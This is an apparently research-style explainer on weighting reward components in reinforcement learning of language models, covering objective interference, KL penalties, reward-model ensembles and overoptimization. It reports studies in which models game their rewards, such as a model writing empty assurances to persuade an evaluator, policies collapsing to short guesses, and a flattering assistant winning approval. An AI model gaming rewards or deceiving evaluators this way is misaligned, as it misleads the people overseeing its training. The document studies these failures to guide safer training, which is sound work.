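They tested their own controller, COVER, and nine published methods of combining objectives on three small models. Five of the published methods, including the plain weighted sum with equal weights, combine the rewards, and the other four combine the gradients. They counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another objective improved after that peak.

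Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of those runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the newer Qwen3-1.7B with the plain weighted sum. Interference depended far more on the model than on the method. Repeating the experiment with GRPO gave a similar pattern, with interference in 21 of 30 runs.

Larger models also differed. Accuracy on MATH-500 or a set of algebra problems ended lower than it started for Llama 3.1 8B (0.50 to 0.38) and Ministral 8B (0.74 to 0.51), while Qwen3-8B improved on all three objectives. A developer can't safely assume that a weight change will have the same result in another model, even when the rewards and training procedure are identical.

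Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone, to check that the fall in accuracy came from the other objectives and not from reinforcement learning being unstable in general.

| Reward used in training | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Final conciseness | Response length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
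| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy ended at 0.535 when it was the only reward and at 0.359 when it was combined with the two other rewards. It fell 0.059 from its peak in the first case and 0.141 in the second, so most of the second drop came from training on the objectives together. Even with all three rewards, accuracy ended far above the starting model's 0.020.

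The accuracy-only run also shows that a component can improve without any weight. Clarity rose from 0.030 to 0.893 without earning any reward, presumably because both rewards require a boxed answer and working through the steps helps to get it right. Rewarding only clarity helped accuracy less, as accuracy rose to nearly 0.5 and then dropped to 0.134.

These runs compare training with a component to training without it. Lu and Jiang also compared different fixed weights on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. Constraint following was the share of instructions obeyed. "Helpfulness" was only a word count, and extra words added no reward beyond 150.

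| Weights (helpfulness, constraints, conciseness) | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |

Two components had their weights cut. Constraint following got worse as its weight fell from 0.34 to 0.25, but its score stayed above the starting value of about 0.50, so it lost only part of its gain. Conciseness scored higher with a weight of 0.20 than with 0.33, but this comparison may be unreliable because each run measured conciseness against its own earlier responses.

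### Where the covariance law misses

On IFEval with equal weights, the law correctly identified helpfulness as the objective at risk. Helpfulness had the smallest average covariance with the combined reward, and the covariance was negative on about 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value (standard deviation 0.03 over three seeds), while constraint following gained 0.19.

Elsewhere, objectives collapsed without any such sign. Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarize news articles from the XSum dataset, rewarding coverage of a reference summary, faithfulness to it and conciseness. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Yet coverage's covariance with the combined reward was slightly positive on average and negative on only 2% of prompts. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the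 share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. The average covariance was again positive, and almost no prompts had a negative one.

Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law covering only a single step. That explanation seems incomplete, because a series of small rises cannot add up to a fall.

Several other explanations are possible. An average over the whole run can hide a short period of negative covariance, and coverage lost nearly half its value within the first ten updates. Under the law, each prompt's probabilities can also move independently, but a real update changes parameters that all prompts share, so a push towards brevity on one article can shorten the summaries of all the others. Comparing the objectives' gradients would not have given a warning on the mathematics problems either, because those gradients rarely pointed in opposing directions.

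A weight below the law's critical value is therefore good evidence that the component will start to decline, but a weight above it is only weak evidence about how the component will fare by the end of a long run.

Lu and Jiang also offer a partial explanation for the differences between models. Training can stall near solutions that favour easy objectives if the model gives the best response very little probability, or if different tokens' contributions to the gradient cancel out. They add that some of the quantities involved are impractical to compute for modern language models, so a developer can't use the theory to determine in advance which kind of model they have.

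### Attributes left out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what would happen if a reward omitted something entirely and training went on until the combined reward could rise no further. Its model has five premises.

1. The developers care about several attributes of the world, and their utility rises whenever any one of them rises.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising any of them uses up some of what is available.
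3. Each attribute has a lower bound.
4. The proxy reward rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
5. Optimization continues until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose one were still above its lower bound. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without reducing the proxy, and using those resources on an included attribute would raise the proxy, so the process could not have converged.

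This result alone does not imply disaster, because a lower bound may be tolerable. To show that disaster follows, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition, roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This typically holds because each further push brings less benefit and requires giving up more. Under this condition, they prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

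A small positive weight breaks the fourth premise, and the proof fails with it. Lowering the attribute now costs the proxy something, so the process can stop before the attribute reaches its lower bound. Their own example shows the difference. A recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Let the lower bounds be zero, give revenue and engagement a weight of 1, and vary the weight on the other two:

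| Weight on diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 1/3 | 6.71 | 2.24 | 17.9 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

Cutting a component's weight to a third reduces utility by about a tenth. At a weight of 0.1, the outcome is closer to the result of omitting the component entirely than to the optimum.

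In general, no positive weight guarantees that a component is protected. Take two attributes with utility s₁ + s₂ and the constraint e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) ≤ 2. The developers' best outcome is then zero for both. If the proxy gives s₁ a weight of 1 and s₂ a weight of 0.1, optimization lowers s₂ to −1.70. Cutting the weight on s₂ to 0.01 lowers it to −3.92, and cutting it to 0.001 lowers it to −6.22. The loss is finite for every positive weight but grows without bound as the weight approaches zero.

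The other premises fit language models unevenly. Competition between attributes is plausible late in training, but a model that starts out poor at everything can improve on several objectives at once, as Qwen3 did. Training also stops long before the reward reaches its maximum. And the flattery rule's average can't fall below zero, so the harm is limited to, at worst, an assistant that flatters in every response.

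The fourth premise can hold even when every component has substantial weight. No component in the assistant's reward measures whether praise is deserved, either before or after the cut. The rule limited undeserved praise indirectly by discouraging all praise, and the cut weakens that effect.

### Effort and weakly rewarded tasks

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes a worker who divides effort between several tasks and is paid at a different rate for each. One of its examples is paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

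In their model, a worker who puts effort into a task keeps adding effort until the task's rate of pay equals the cost of a little more effort. If that cost depends only on total effort, it is the same for every task, so the worker will split time between two tasks only if both pay equally at the margin. When each task pays a constant rate for effort, a task with even a slightly lower rate gets no effort at all.

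How sharply effort responds to a cut therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a policy has four units of effort to divide between a task with weight 0.6 and one whose weight falls from 0.3 to 0.1:

| Score from e units of effort | Share of effort on the second task at 0.3 | Share at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √e | 20% | 2.7% |
| ln(1 + e) | 25% | 0% |
| e | 0% | 0% |

If returns follow √e, where e is effort, the first bit of effort is extremely productive, so the policy always spends some on the task. If they follow ln(1 + e), the first bit is not as productive, and the cut leads the policy to abandon the task. If returns are constant, the policy was spending no effort on the task even at the old weight.

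Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to reward models. For each quality, they divide the weight that drives the model's behaviour by the developers' true valuation, and call the result a distortion index. They state that a quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, even if the reward measures it. The threshold can't be right as stated. Suppose the reward gave two of three equally valuable qualities half their true weight and omitted the third. All three indices would be below 1, but if total effort is fixed, all three qualities can't get too little of it. The two measured qualities would get more than their ideal share. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on its index relative to the others, which is another reason to look at all the weights when cutting one. The paper is theoretical and leaves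 experiments to future work.

The effort model suits components such as checking, explanation and detail, which compete for space in a response of limited length much as a worker's tasks compete for effort. It suits the flattery rule less well, because leaving out flattery takes no effort. Compliance with that rule falls because flattery earns approval, an effect the covariance captures directly.

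The economic results are also too optimistic when applied to policies. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay, so a fixed wage can be the best contract when an important task can't be measured. For example, a teacher who enjoys discussing novels may keep doing so. A policy can't be relied on to keep its good habits in the same way, because training changes the habits themselves.

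Their remedy does apply to the assistant. When tasks compete, an employer can strengthen the incentive for one by paying more for it or by paying less for the competing tasks. Reducing the weight on approval is the equivalent of the second option.

### When a small cut causes a large jump

The developers who cut the flattery rule's weight wanted a somewhat warmer assistant. A weighted sum may be unable to deliver one. Suppose the rule gives half marks for mild praise, and that three responses to the short story are equally correct, so that only approval and the rule matter:

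| Response | Approval | Rule | Reward with rule at 0.3 | At 0.2 | At 0.15 | At 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | 0.6 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Warm | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.495 | 0.47 |
| Gushing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The warm response never scores highest, because it outscores the measured one only when the rule's weight is below 0.12 and the gushing one only when the weight is above 0.24. As the weight falls below 0.18, the highest-scoring response changes from measured to gushing.

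The warm response doesn't win at any weight because it lies below the straight line between the measured response and the gushing one. At a rule score of 0.5, that line passes through an approval of 0.75. If users gave the warm response an approval of 0.8, it would lie above the line and win at every weight between 0.12 and 0.24. Cutting the weight to 0.2 would then produce the response the developers wanted, but cutting it to 0.1 would produce the gushing one.

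This is a well-known property of weighted sums. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) notes that varying the weights may miss some of the best available trade-offs unless the problem is convex, and a convex problem has no inward bends like this one. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), 100 runs with weighted sums on a problem of this shape found only extreme solutions. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), 11 weight settings similarly failed to recover the inward-bending part of the curve on a small reinforcement learning test problem. None of these tests involved language models.

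Language models choose responses at random, which adds a complication. A policy that gives the measured response half the time and the gushing one half the time averages 0.75 on approval and 0.5 on the rule. Those averages beat the scores of a policy that is always warm. But the developers probably don't want an assistant that gushes in half its responses. Their preference is about individual responses, and no weighting of these two scores can express it.

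### What a KL penalty limits

The step in the covariance law includes a penalty for moving away from the current policy. This penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance the policy moves, because it is always measured from the latest policy. In the two-response example, flattery rose from 1% to 99% despite the penalty.

A KL penalty measured from the starting model does limit the total. With strength β, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has the same form as the single step, with 1/β in place of η and the starting model in place of the current policy. Each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(R/β) and rescaled. For the measured and flattering responses, with the rule at 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.08, the final rate of flattery is:

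| β | Starting model flatters 1% of the time | Starting model flatters 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 68% |
| 0.02 | 36% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 97% | more than 99% |

The penalty turns the sudden switch at 0.18 into a gradual change, and a strong penalty can keep a rare behaviour rare. It offers much less protection when the starting model already shows the behaviour often. Lu and Jiang note that the penalty can't make a response possible if the starting model would never give it. However, language models give almost every response some small probability.

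GRPO weakens this protection because it standardizes the rewards but not the penalty. If a group contains both responses and no other differences in reward, their advantages differ by at least 2, however small the gap in raw reward. A β of 0.05 would hold flattery to 4.8% when the gap is 0.08, but it has little effect when the gap is 2.

The penalty is also the same for good and bad changes. Increasing a habit's frequency from 1% of responses to 100% adds a penalty of β ln 100, or about 4.6β, whether the habit is flattering the user or checking the arithmetic. Raising β enough to stop the flattery may also stop the improvements the training was meant to produce.

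Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that gains in a suitably chosen proxy are real gains if the attributes it omits stay constant. Limiting the overall amount of change is only a rough substitute for holding those attributes constant, because even under a small KL limit, a policy can change almost entirely by becoming more flattering if flattery raises the reward fastest.

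## Checking whether the component was catching errors in the others

The covariance law predicts whether a component's own score will fall after a cut in its weight, but the developers may not mind if it does. They may still need the component, because it can matter more for correcting errors in other components than for what it measures. For example, a little flattery might do no harm in itself, but the responses that the rule against flattery marks down are often the ones that the approval model overrates.

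In the batch used earlier to estimate the critical weight, flattering responses scored 0.5 higher on approval than the rest. With an approval weight of 0.6, this adds 0.30 to their combined reward. If independent judges find that none of the extra approval was deserved, the rule needs a weight of 0.3 to cancel the error, the same as its weight before the cut. If half of the extra approval was deserved, a weight of 0.15 is enough. A weight of 0.1 is enough only if at least two thirds was deserved.

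The flattery rule's score may have no correlation with quality, since many plain responses are bad and some flattering ones are good. Adding it to the approval score can still make the sum a better guide to quality than approval alone. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Developers who measure how well each component predicts human ratings, and then cut the weakest, could remove it by mistake. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update may describe a real case in which a check on flattery was lost.

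### What errors do when nothing catches them

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against a single flawed reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true objective. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

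They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO was designed to simplify. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these formulas:

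best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The parameter α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they erode. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000.

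They attribute the two parameters mainly to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy reduces the gains but doesn't make the gold score fall. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score falls mostly because of responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better because they were in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A component that penalizes very long answers would then have little effect early in training and much more later, so logs from early in a run aren't enough to conclude that it is unnecessary.

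In these experiments, a KL penalty could not replace such a check. It had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The experiments used GPT-3 models and one reward model at a time, and the gold model only imitated human judgment. Later studies found the same rise and fall, but the fitted formulas are too specific to those experiments to predict where a current training run will peak.

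### Combining several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with five proxies instead of one. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The disagreement rate among human annotators is often about 25%, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels wrong. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the proxies had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion.

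They compared three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, R_k, whose mean is m:

- the mean itself, m = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ,
- the worst case, min Rᵢ, and
- the mean with a variance penalty, m − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − m)².

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score never declined under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

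Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced its performance.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five proxies disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. So training on the mean had moved the policy towards responses that some proxies rated much higher than others.

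Keeping several reward models in memory takes a lot of computing resources, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explores a less demanding way to estimate a single model's uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

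### What a dissenting member is worth

Suppose four members of an ensemble score an exploit at +2 and the fifth scores it at −3, while all five score an honest answer at +1.

| Combination rule | Exploit | Honest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 1.00 | 1 |
| Fifth member at half weight | 1.44 | 1 |
| Fifth member removed | 2.00 | 1 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 0.60 | 1 |
| Minimum | −3.00 | 1 |

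With equal weights, the two responses tie. Halving the fifth member's weight raises the exploit's weighted average to (4 × 2 − 0.5 × 3)/4.5 = 1.44, so training would favour it. Because the responses start out tied, any cut to the fifth member's weight has this effect.

The variance penalty has the opposite effect, because it gives extra weight to low scores. To see how much, differentiate the penalized score with respect to one member's score Rᵢ. The mean contributes 1/k. The variance contributes (2/k)(Rᵢ − m), because the terms that come from the change in m itself cancel. The member's implicit weight is therefore

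(1/k)(1 − 2λ(Rᵢ − m)).

For the exploit, m = 1 and λ = 0.1. The four members that favour it each have a weight of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, and the fifth has a weight of 0.2 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.36. These weights measure how much the penalized score would change if a member's score changed slightly. Averaging the members' scores with these weights would not give the penalized score of 0.60.

The formula favours only members that score below the mean. If four members gave a response 0 and a fifth gave it 5, the fifth member's weight would be 0.04. Favouring a low scorer and reducing the weight of a high scorer both make the combined reward more cautious. Developers who cut the weight of whichever member disagrees most would also reduce the fifth member's weight in this example, where it overrates the response. But on the exploit, they would cut the weight of the member that the penalty favours, whose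 weight it more than doubles relative to the others.

A large penalty can be too cautious. At λ = 1, the exploit's penalized score is −3, equal to the lowest member's score, and at λ = 2 it is −7, below every member's score. The implicit weights also become negative for members that score far above the mean. At λ = 1, the combined reward would fall from −3 to −3.36 if the score of one of the four favourable members rose by one point.

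*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a rule that avoids both problems:

−β log[(1/k) Σ e^(−Rᵢ/β)]

Here β controls how cautious the rule is. The rule approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. Each member's implicit weight is proportional to e^(−Rᵢ/β), so it is always positive. Setting β = 5 corresponds to λ = 0.1 and gives the exploit a score of 0.52, with a weight of 0.40 on the fifth member and 0.15 on each of the others. The paper still recommends the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution.

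All these rules assume that the members estimate the same quantity on the same scale. Reward models that learn from comparisons often don't share a scale, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. One member may have a lower constant than the others, so that it always supplies the minimum. The assistant's components measure different things, so a variance penalty across them would lower the reward for a correct answer because it was unpopular. Constrained training, which sets limits on individual components, is one alternative.

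The example also assumes the fifth member is right. If the response it scores at −3 is actually excellent, the fifth member is wrong, and cutting its weight improves the reward. The five scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the fifth member is right.

### Errors that no member catches

An ensemble helps only if some member gives the exploit a low score. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how often that happens. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs were used to pick the best of 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time.

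Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling using the largest of these reward models beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% with the average single reward model. How the members' scores were combined made little difference. Taking the mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the minimum did worse overall.

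Several exploits survived even with different pretraining runs:

- On a dialogue task, the share of answers that contained lists rose to roughly 50%. In the human preference data it was about 8%, among both preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original. The preference data favoured length and copying only slightly.
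- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so a variance penalty had no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases, but their members often give similar wrong scores to responses far from their training data.

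Their conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, who found that a suitable ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization. One likely reason is the source of the labels. When a gold model supplies them, much of the error comes from small proxies and wrong labels, and this error varies between ensemble members. Human preference data may also contain patterns that every member learns and extends too far.

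Later theory supports the pessimistic view. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the policy trained on the average of all possible members. Averaging n members shrinks their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n but doesn't remove a bias they share.

Afrin and Shihab calculate a limit on how much best-of-n selection can exploit an ensemble's errors. If v is the variance of the ensemble's average error, and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any offset shared by all responses to the prompt. If each judge's error has standard deviation σ, the limit for the best of 32 responses is 2.6σ with one judge and 1.2σ with five independent judges. If the five judges' errors have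 a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.0σ, and even an infinite number of such judges would reduce it only to 1.9σ. In one of their tests with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed evaluators sharing an error during reinforcement learning. They rewarded a small Qwen model for persuading an evaluator that its answers to school mathematics problems were correct. The evaluator didn't see the true answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and later collapsed, while the reward kept increasing. The model had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four evaluators, three of them from other model families, made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

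Giving the evaluator the true answer on just 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these prompts anchor what the evaluator treats as correct. The scale of the reward may also have helped. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes", so it has no lower limit. If the evaluator is given the true answer and assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.0001 for a wrong answer, the reward is −9.2, which averages −0.092 over all prompts. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.97 on the other 99% of prompts adds only 0.074 to the average. A check that rarely applies can therefore outweigh a common exploit if its penalty is large enough. Their algorithm didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, which would have limited the size of that penalty.

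These results suggest that the most valuable check is one that makes different errors from the other components. The flattery rule is a good candidate because it isn't learned from users' preferences, so it can't pick up their taste for praise. Reducing its weight could do more harm than reducing the weight of one of five similar approval models by the same proportion.

### Evidence from changing a single member

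Most ensemble studies compare combination rules and give every member the same weight. Coste and colleagues varied the number of members and found that ensembles of four and five usually performed about equally well, while ensembles of three were noticeably worse. This is weak evidence of what happens when an ensemble loses a particular member.

Afrin and Shihab came closer, although they selected among finished answers and did not train a policy. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Equal weights selected a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty, and weights based on the judges' error covariances each selected one for 13, and the best single judge did so for 9. A one-problem difference is too small to show that any of these rules is better than equal weights. They also tested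 all 31 possible combinations of the five judges, but averaged the results over combinations of the same size, which hides the effect of removing any particular judge.

Few if any experiments seem to have cut one reward model's weight in an ensemble and then trained a language model with reinforcement learning. In the nearest equivalent, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train two models that fill in missing parts of images. Nine reward models ranked the candidate images, and each image's average rank decided whether it counted as better or worse.

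One of the nine, VQAScore, had proved unreliable. Training on its choices alone made both image models slightly worse on the main benchmark, as rated by GPT-4. Removing it from the ensemble raised GPT-4's ratings from 83.05 to 83.66 for one image model and from 87.61 to 88.97 for the other, so removing a member does not always weaken an ensemble.

The gains may be partly noise, though. The first gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.89 that Yuan and colleagues report for GPT-4's ratings of that model. They also tried weighting each reward model by the GPT-4 rating it achieved when used alone, which raised the second image model's rating to 89.19. Those ratings differed by only about 1%. If the weights were proportional to the ratings, the weights were almost equal, and much of the improvement probably came from chance differences between training runs. Yuan and colleagues also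 used GPT-4's ratings both to set the weights and to evaluate the results, and they warn that such weighting may make reward hacking worse.

They did at least have evidence against VQAScore from outside the ensemble before they removed it. Low agreement with the other eight components would not have been enough to justify removing it.

### A test to run before the cut

Developers can collect the same kind of evidence by finding responses that only this component penalizes and having independent judges assess them. Ordinary logs may contain few such responses, but best-of-n sampling can find more without any training. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so best-of-n is a reasonable trial run for reinforcement learning.

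For the assistant, the developers could sample 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and select the best response twice, once with the flattery rule weighted at 0.3 and once at 0.1. On most prompts, both weights will select the same response. Where the selections differ, the response selected at 0.1 has the higher combined score for approval and correctness, and only the rule's greater weight kept it from being selected at 0.3. Judges then compare the two responses without knowing their scores or which weight selected each one.

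Suppose the winner changes on 60 prompts, and the judges prefer the old winner on 45 and the new winner on 15. Then the rule was mostly catching errors, and the cut would make the selected response worse on a net 30 prompts, or 6% of the total. If the judges were split 30 to 30, the rule would be blocking good responses as often as bad ones, and the cut would do little harm on these prompts. The judges should also record whether the praise in each response is deserved, so that the developers can estimate how much of the extra approval the rule should cancel.

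The judges must not share the approval model's errors. Users who rate responses at a glance may like flattery for the same reasons as the users whose ratings trained that model. Eisenstein and colleagues saw less reward hacking when their evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the reward models than when they used a separate language model. Changing the evaluator does not guarantee a reliable check, however. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judge models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also prove that random noise in an outside judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. For short stories, the developers probably need several people to read each story in full and judge it independently.

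A small number of changed winners is weaker evidence than it seems, because the samples can miss rare exploits. If the policy flatters in 1% of its responses, 64 samples will include a flattering response for only about 47% of prompts. Training can also produce exploits that the current policy almost never writes. The developers should repeat the comparison with responses from a short training run at the proposed weight before they commit to a long one.

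## Training experiments that changed the weights

Developers can use logged scores and best-of-n trials to anticipate problems from cutting a weight, but neither method trains the policy. A few research groups have trained models under deliberately chosen weights and then measured every component. To isolate a weight's effect, an experiment has to change the weight while keeping the model, data and training budget the same. It also needs a measure of the true objective that doesn't depend on the weights, to distinguish exploitation from an intended tradeoff. Several published experiments meet only one of these requirements.

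### Misweighted rewards in simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used simulations of traffic control, the response to COVID and blood glucose control, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each, then built nine flawed versions in all. Four kept every term but gave one too little weight. The other five replaced a term, dropped one, added one, or measured one over too small an area. They trained agents on each flawed reward, using neural networks whose sizes varied by two to four orders of magnitude, and tracked the true reward the agents earned.

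| Simulation | Term with too little weight | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID response | Health cost | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No, but it fell with longer training |

Four of the five other flaws lowered the true reward, three of them abruptly. In one of these cases, the reward measured the average speed of cars on a highway instead of the average commute time. Small networks slowed the traffic slightly to let a car merge from the ramp. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp instead, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

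In these experiments, giving a term too little weight did less damage than leaving a term out or using the wrong one. The comparison is loose because the experiments varied the terms as well as the type of flaw. In the COVID simulation, for example, the agents coped with an underweighted health term, but the term that the researchers left out was the political one.

The fall in true reward in the lane-change case is exploitation, since the researchers defined the true reward themselves and the agents lowered it while raising the flawed one. But Pan and colleagues varied the agents, not the weights, so their results don't show how much of the loss a larger penalty on lane changes would have prevented. The Riverraid result is more useful for planning a trial run, because the flawed and true rewards rose together at first and separated only later. A short run would have made the low weight look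 safe.

### Losing the component with the largest weight

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight responses, no KL penalty and a limit of 512 tokens per response. Each run combined a reward for correctness with a second reward. The second was either a brevity reward, which gave a score of 1 to any response under 200 tokens, or a deliberately faulty check, which gave a score of 1 to any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

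They tried weighting correctness and the other reward equally, and weighting them 0.9 and 0.1. As a control, they also did a run on correctness alone. The table gives the results on 1,498 held-out problems.

| Model and weights (correctness, other) | Brevity: accuracy | Brevity: short responses | Negative answers: accuracy | Negative answers: rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 6.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
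| Qwen3-1.7B, correctness only | 31.0% | 11.4% | 31.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 0.9 and 0.1 | 15.5% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, equal | 11.9% | 100% | 2.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 50.3% | 19.9% | 50.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.0% | 100% | 49.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, equal | 20.7% | 100% | 3.4% | 100% |

With equal weights on brevity, both models ended up giving responses of about nine tokens, just enough for an answer template with a guess in it. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the smaller model answered 1. The model from the control run worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4.

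Training sacrificed correctness, even in three of the four runs that gave it a weight of 0.9 and the other reward 0.1. Looking for neglect only among components with small weights would have missed all three cases. Correctness was neglected because it was hard to earn. In groups where no response was correct, the other reward determined every advantage despite its weight of 0.1, as the earlier calculation of safe weights predicts.

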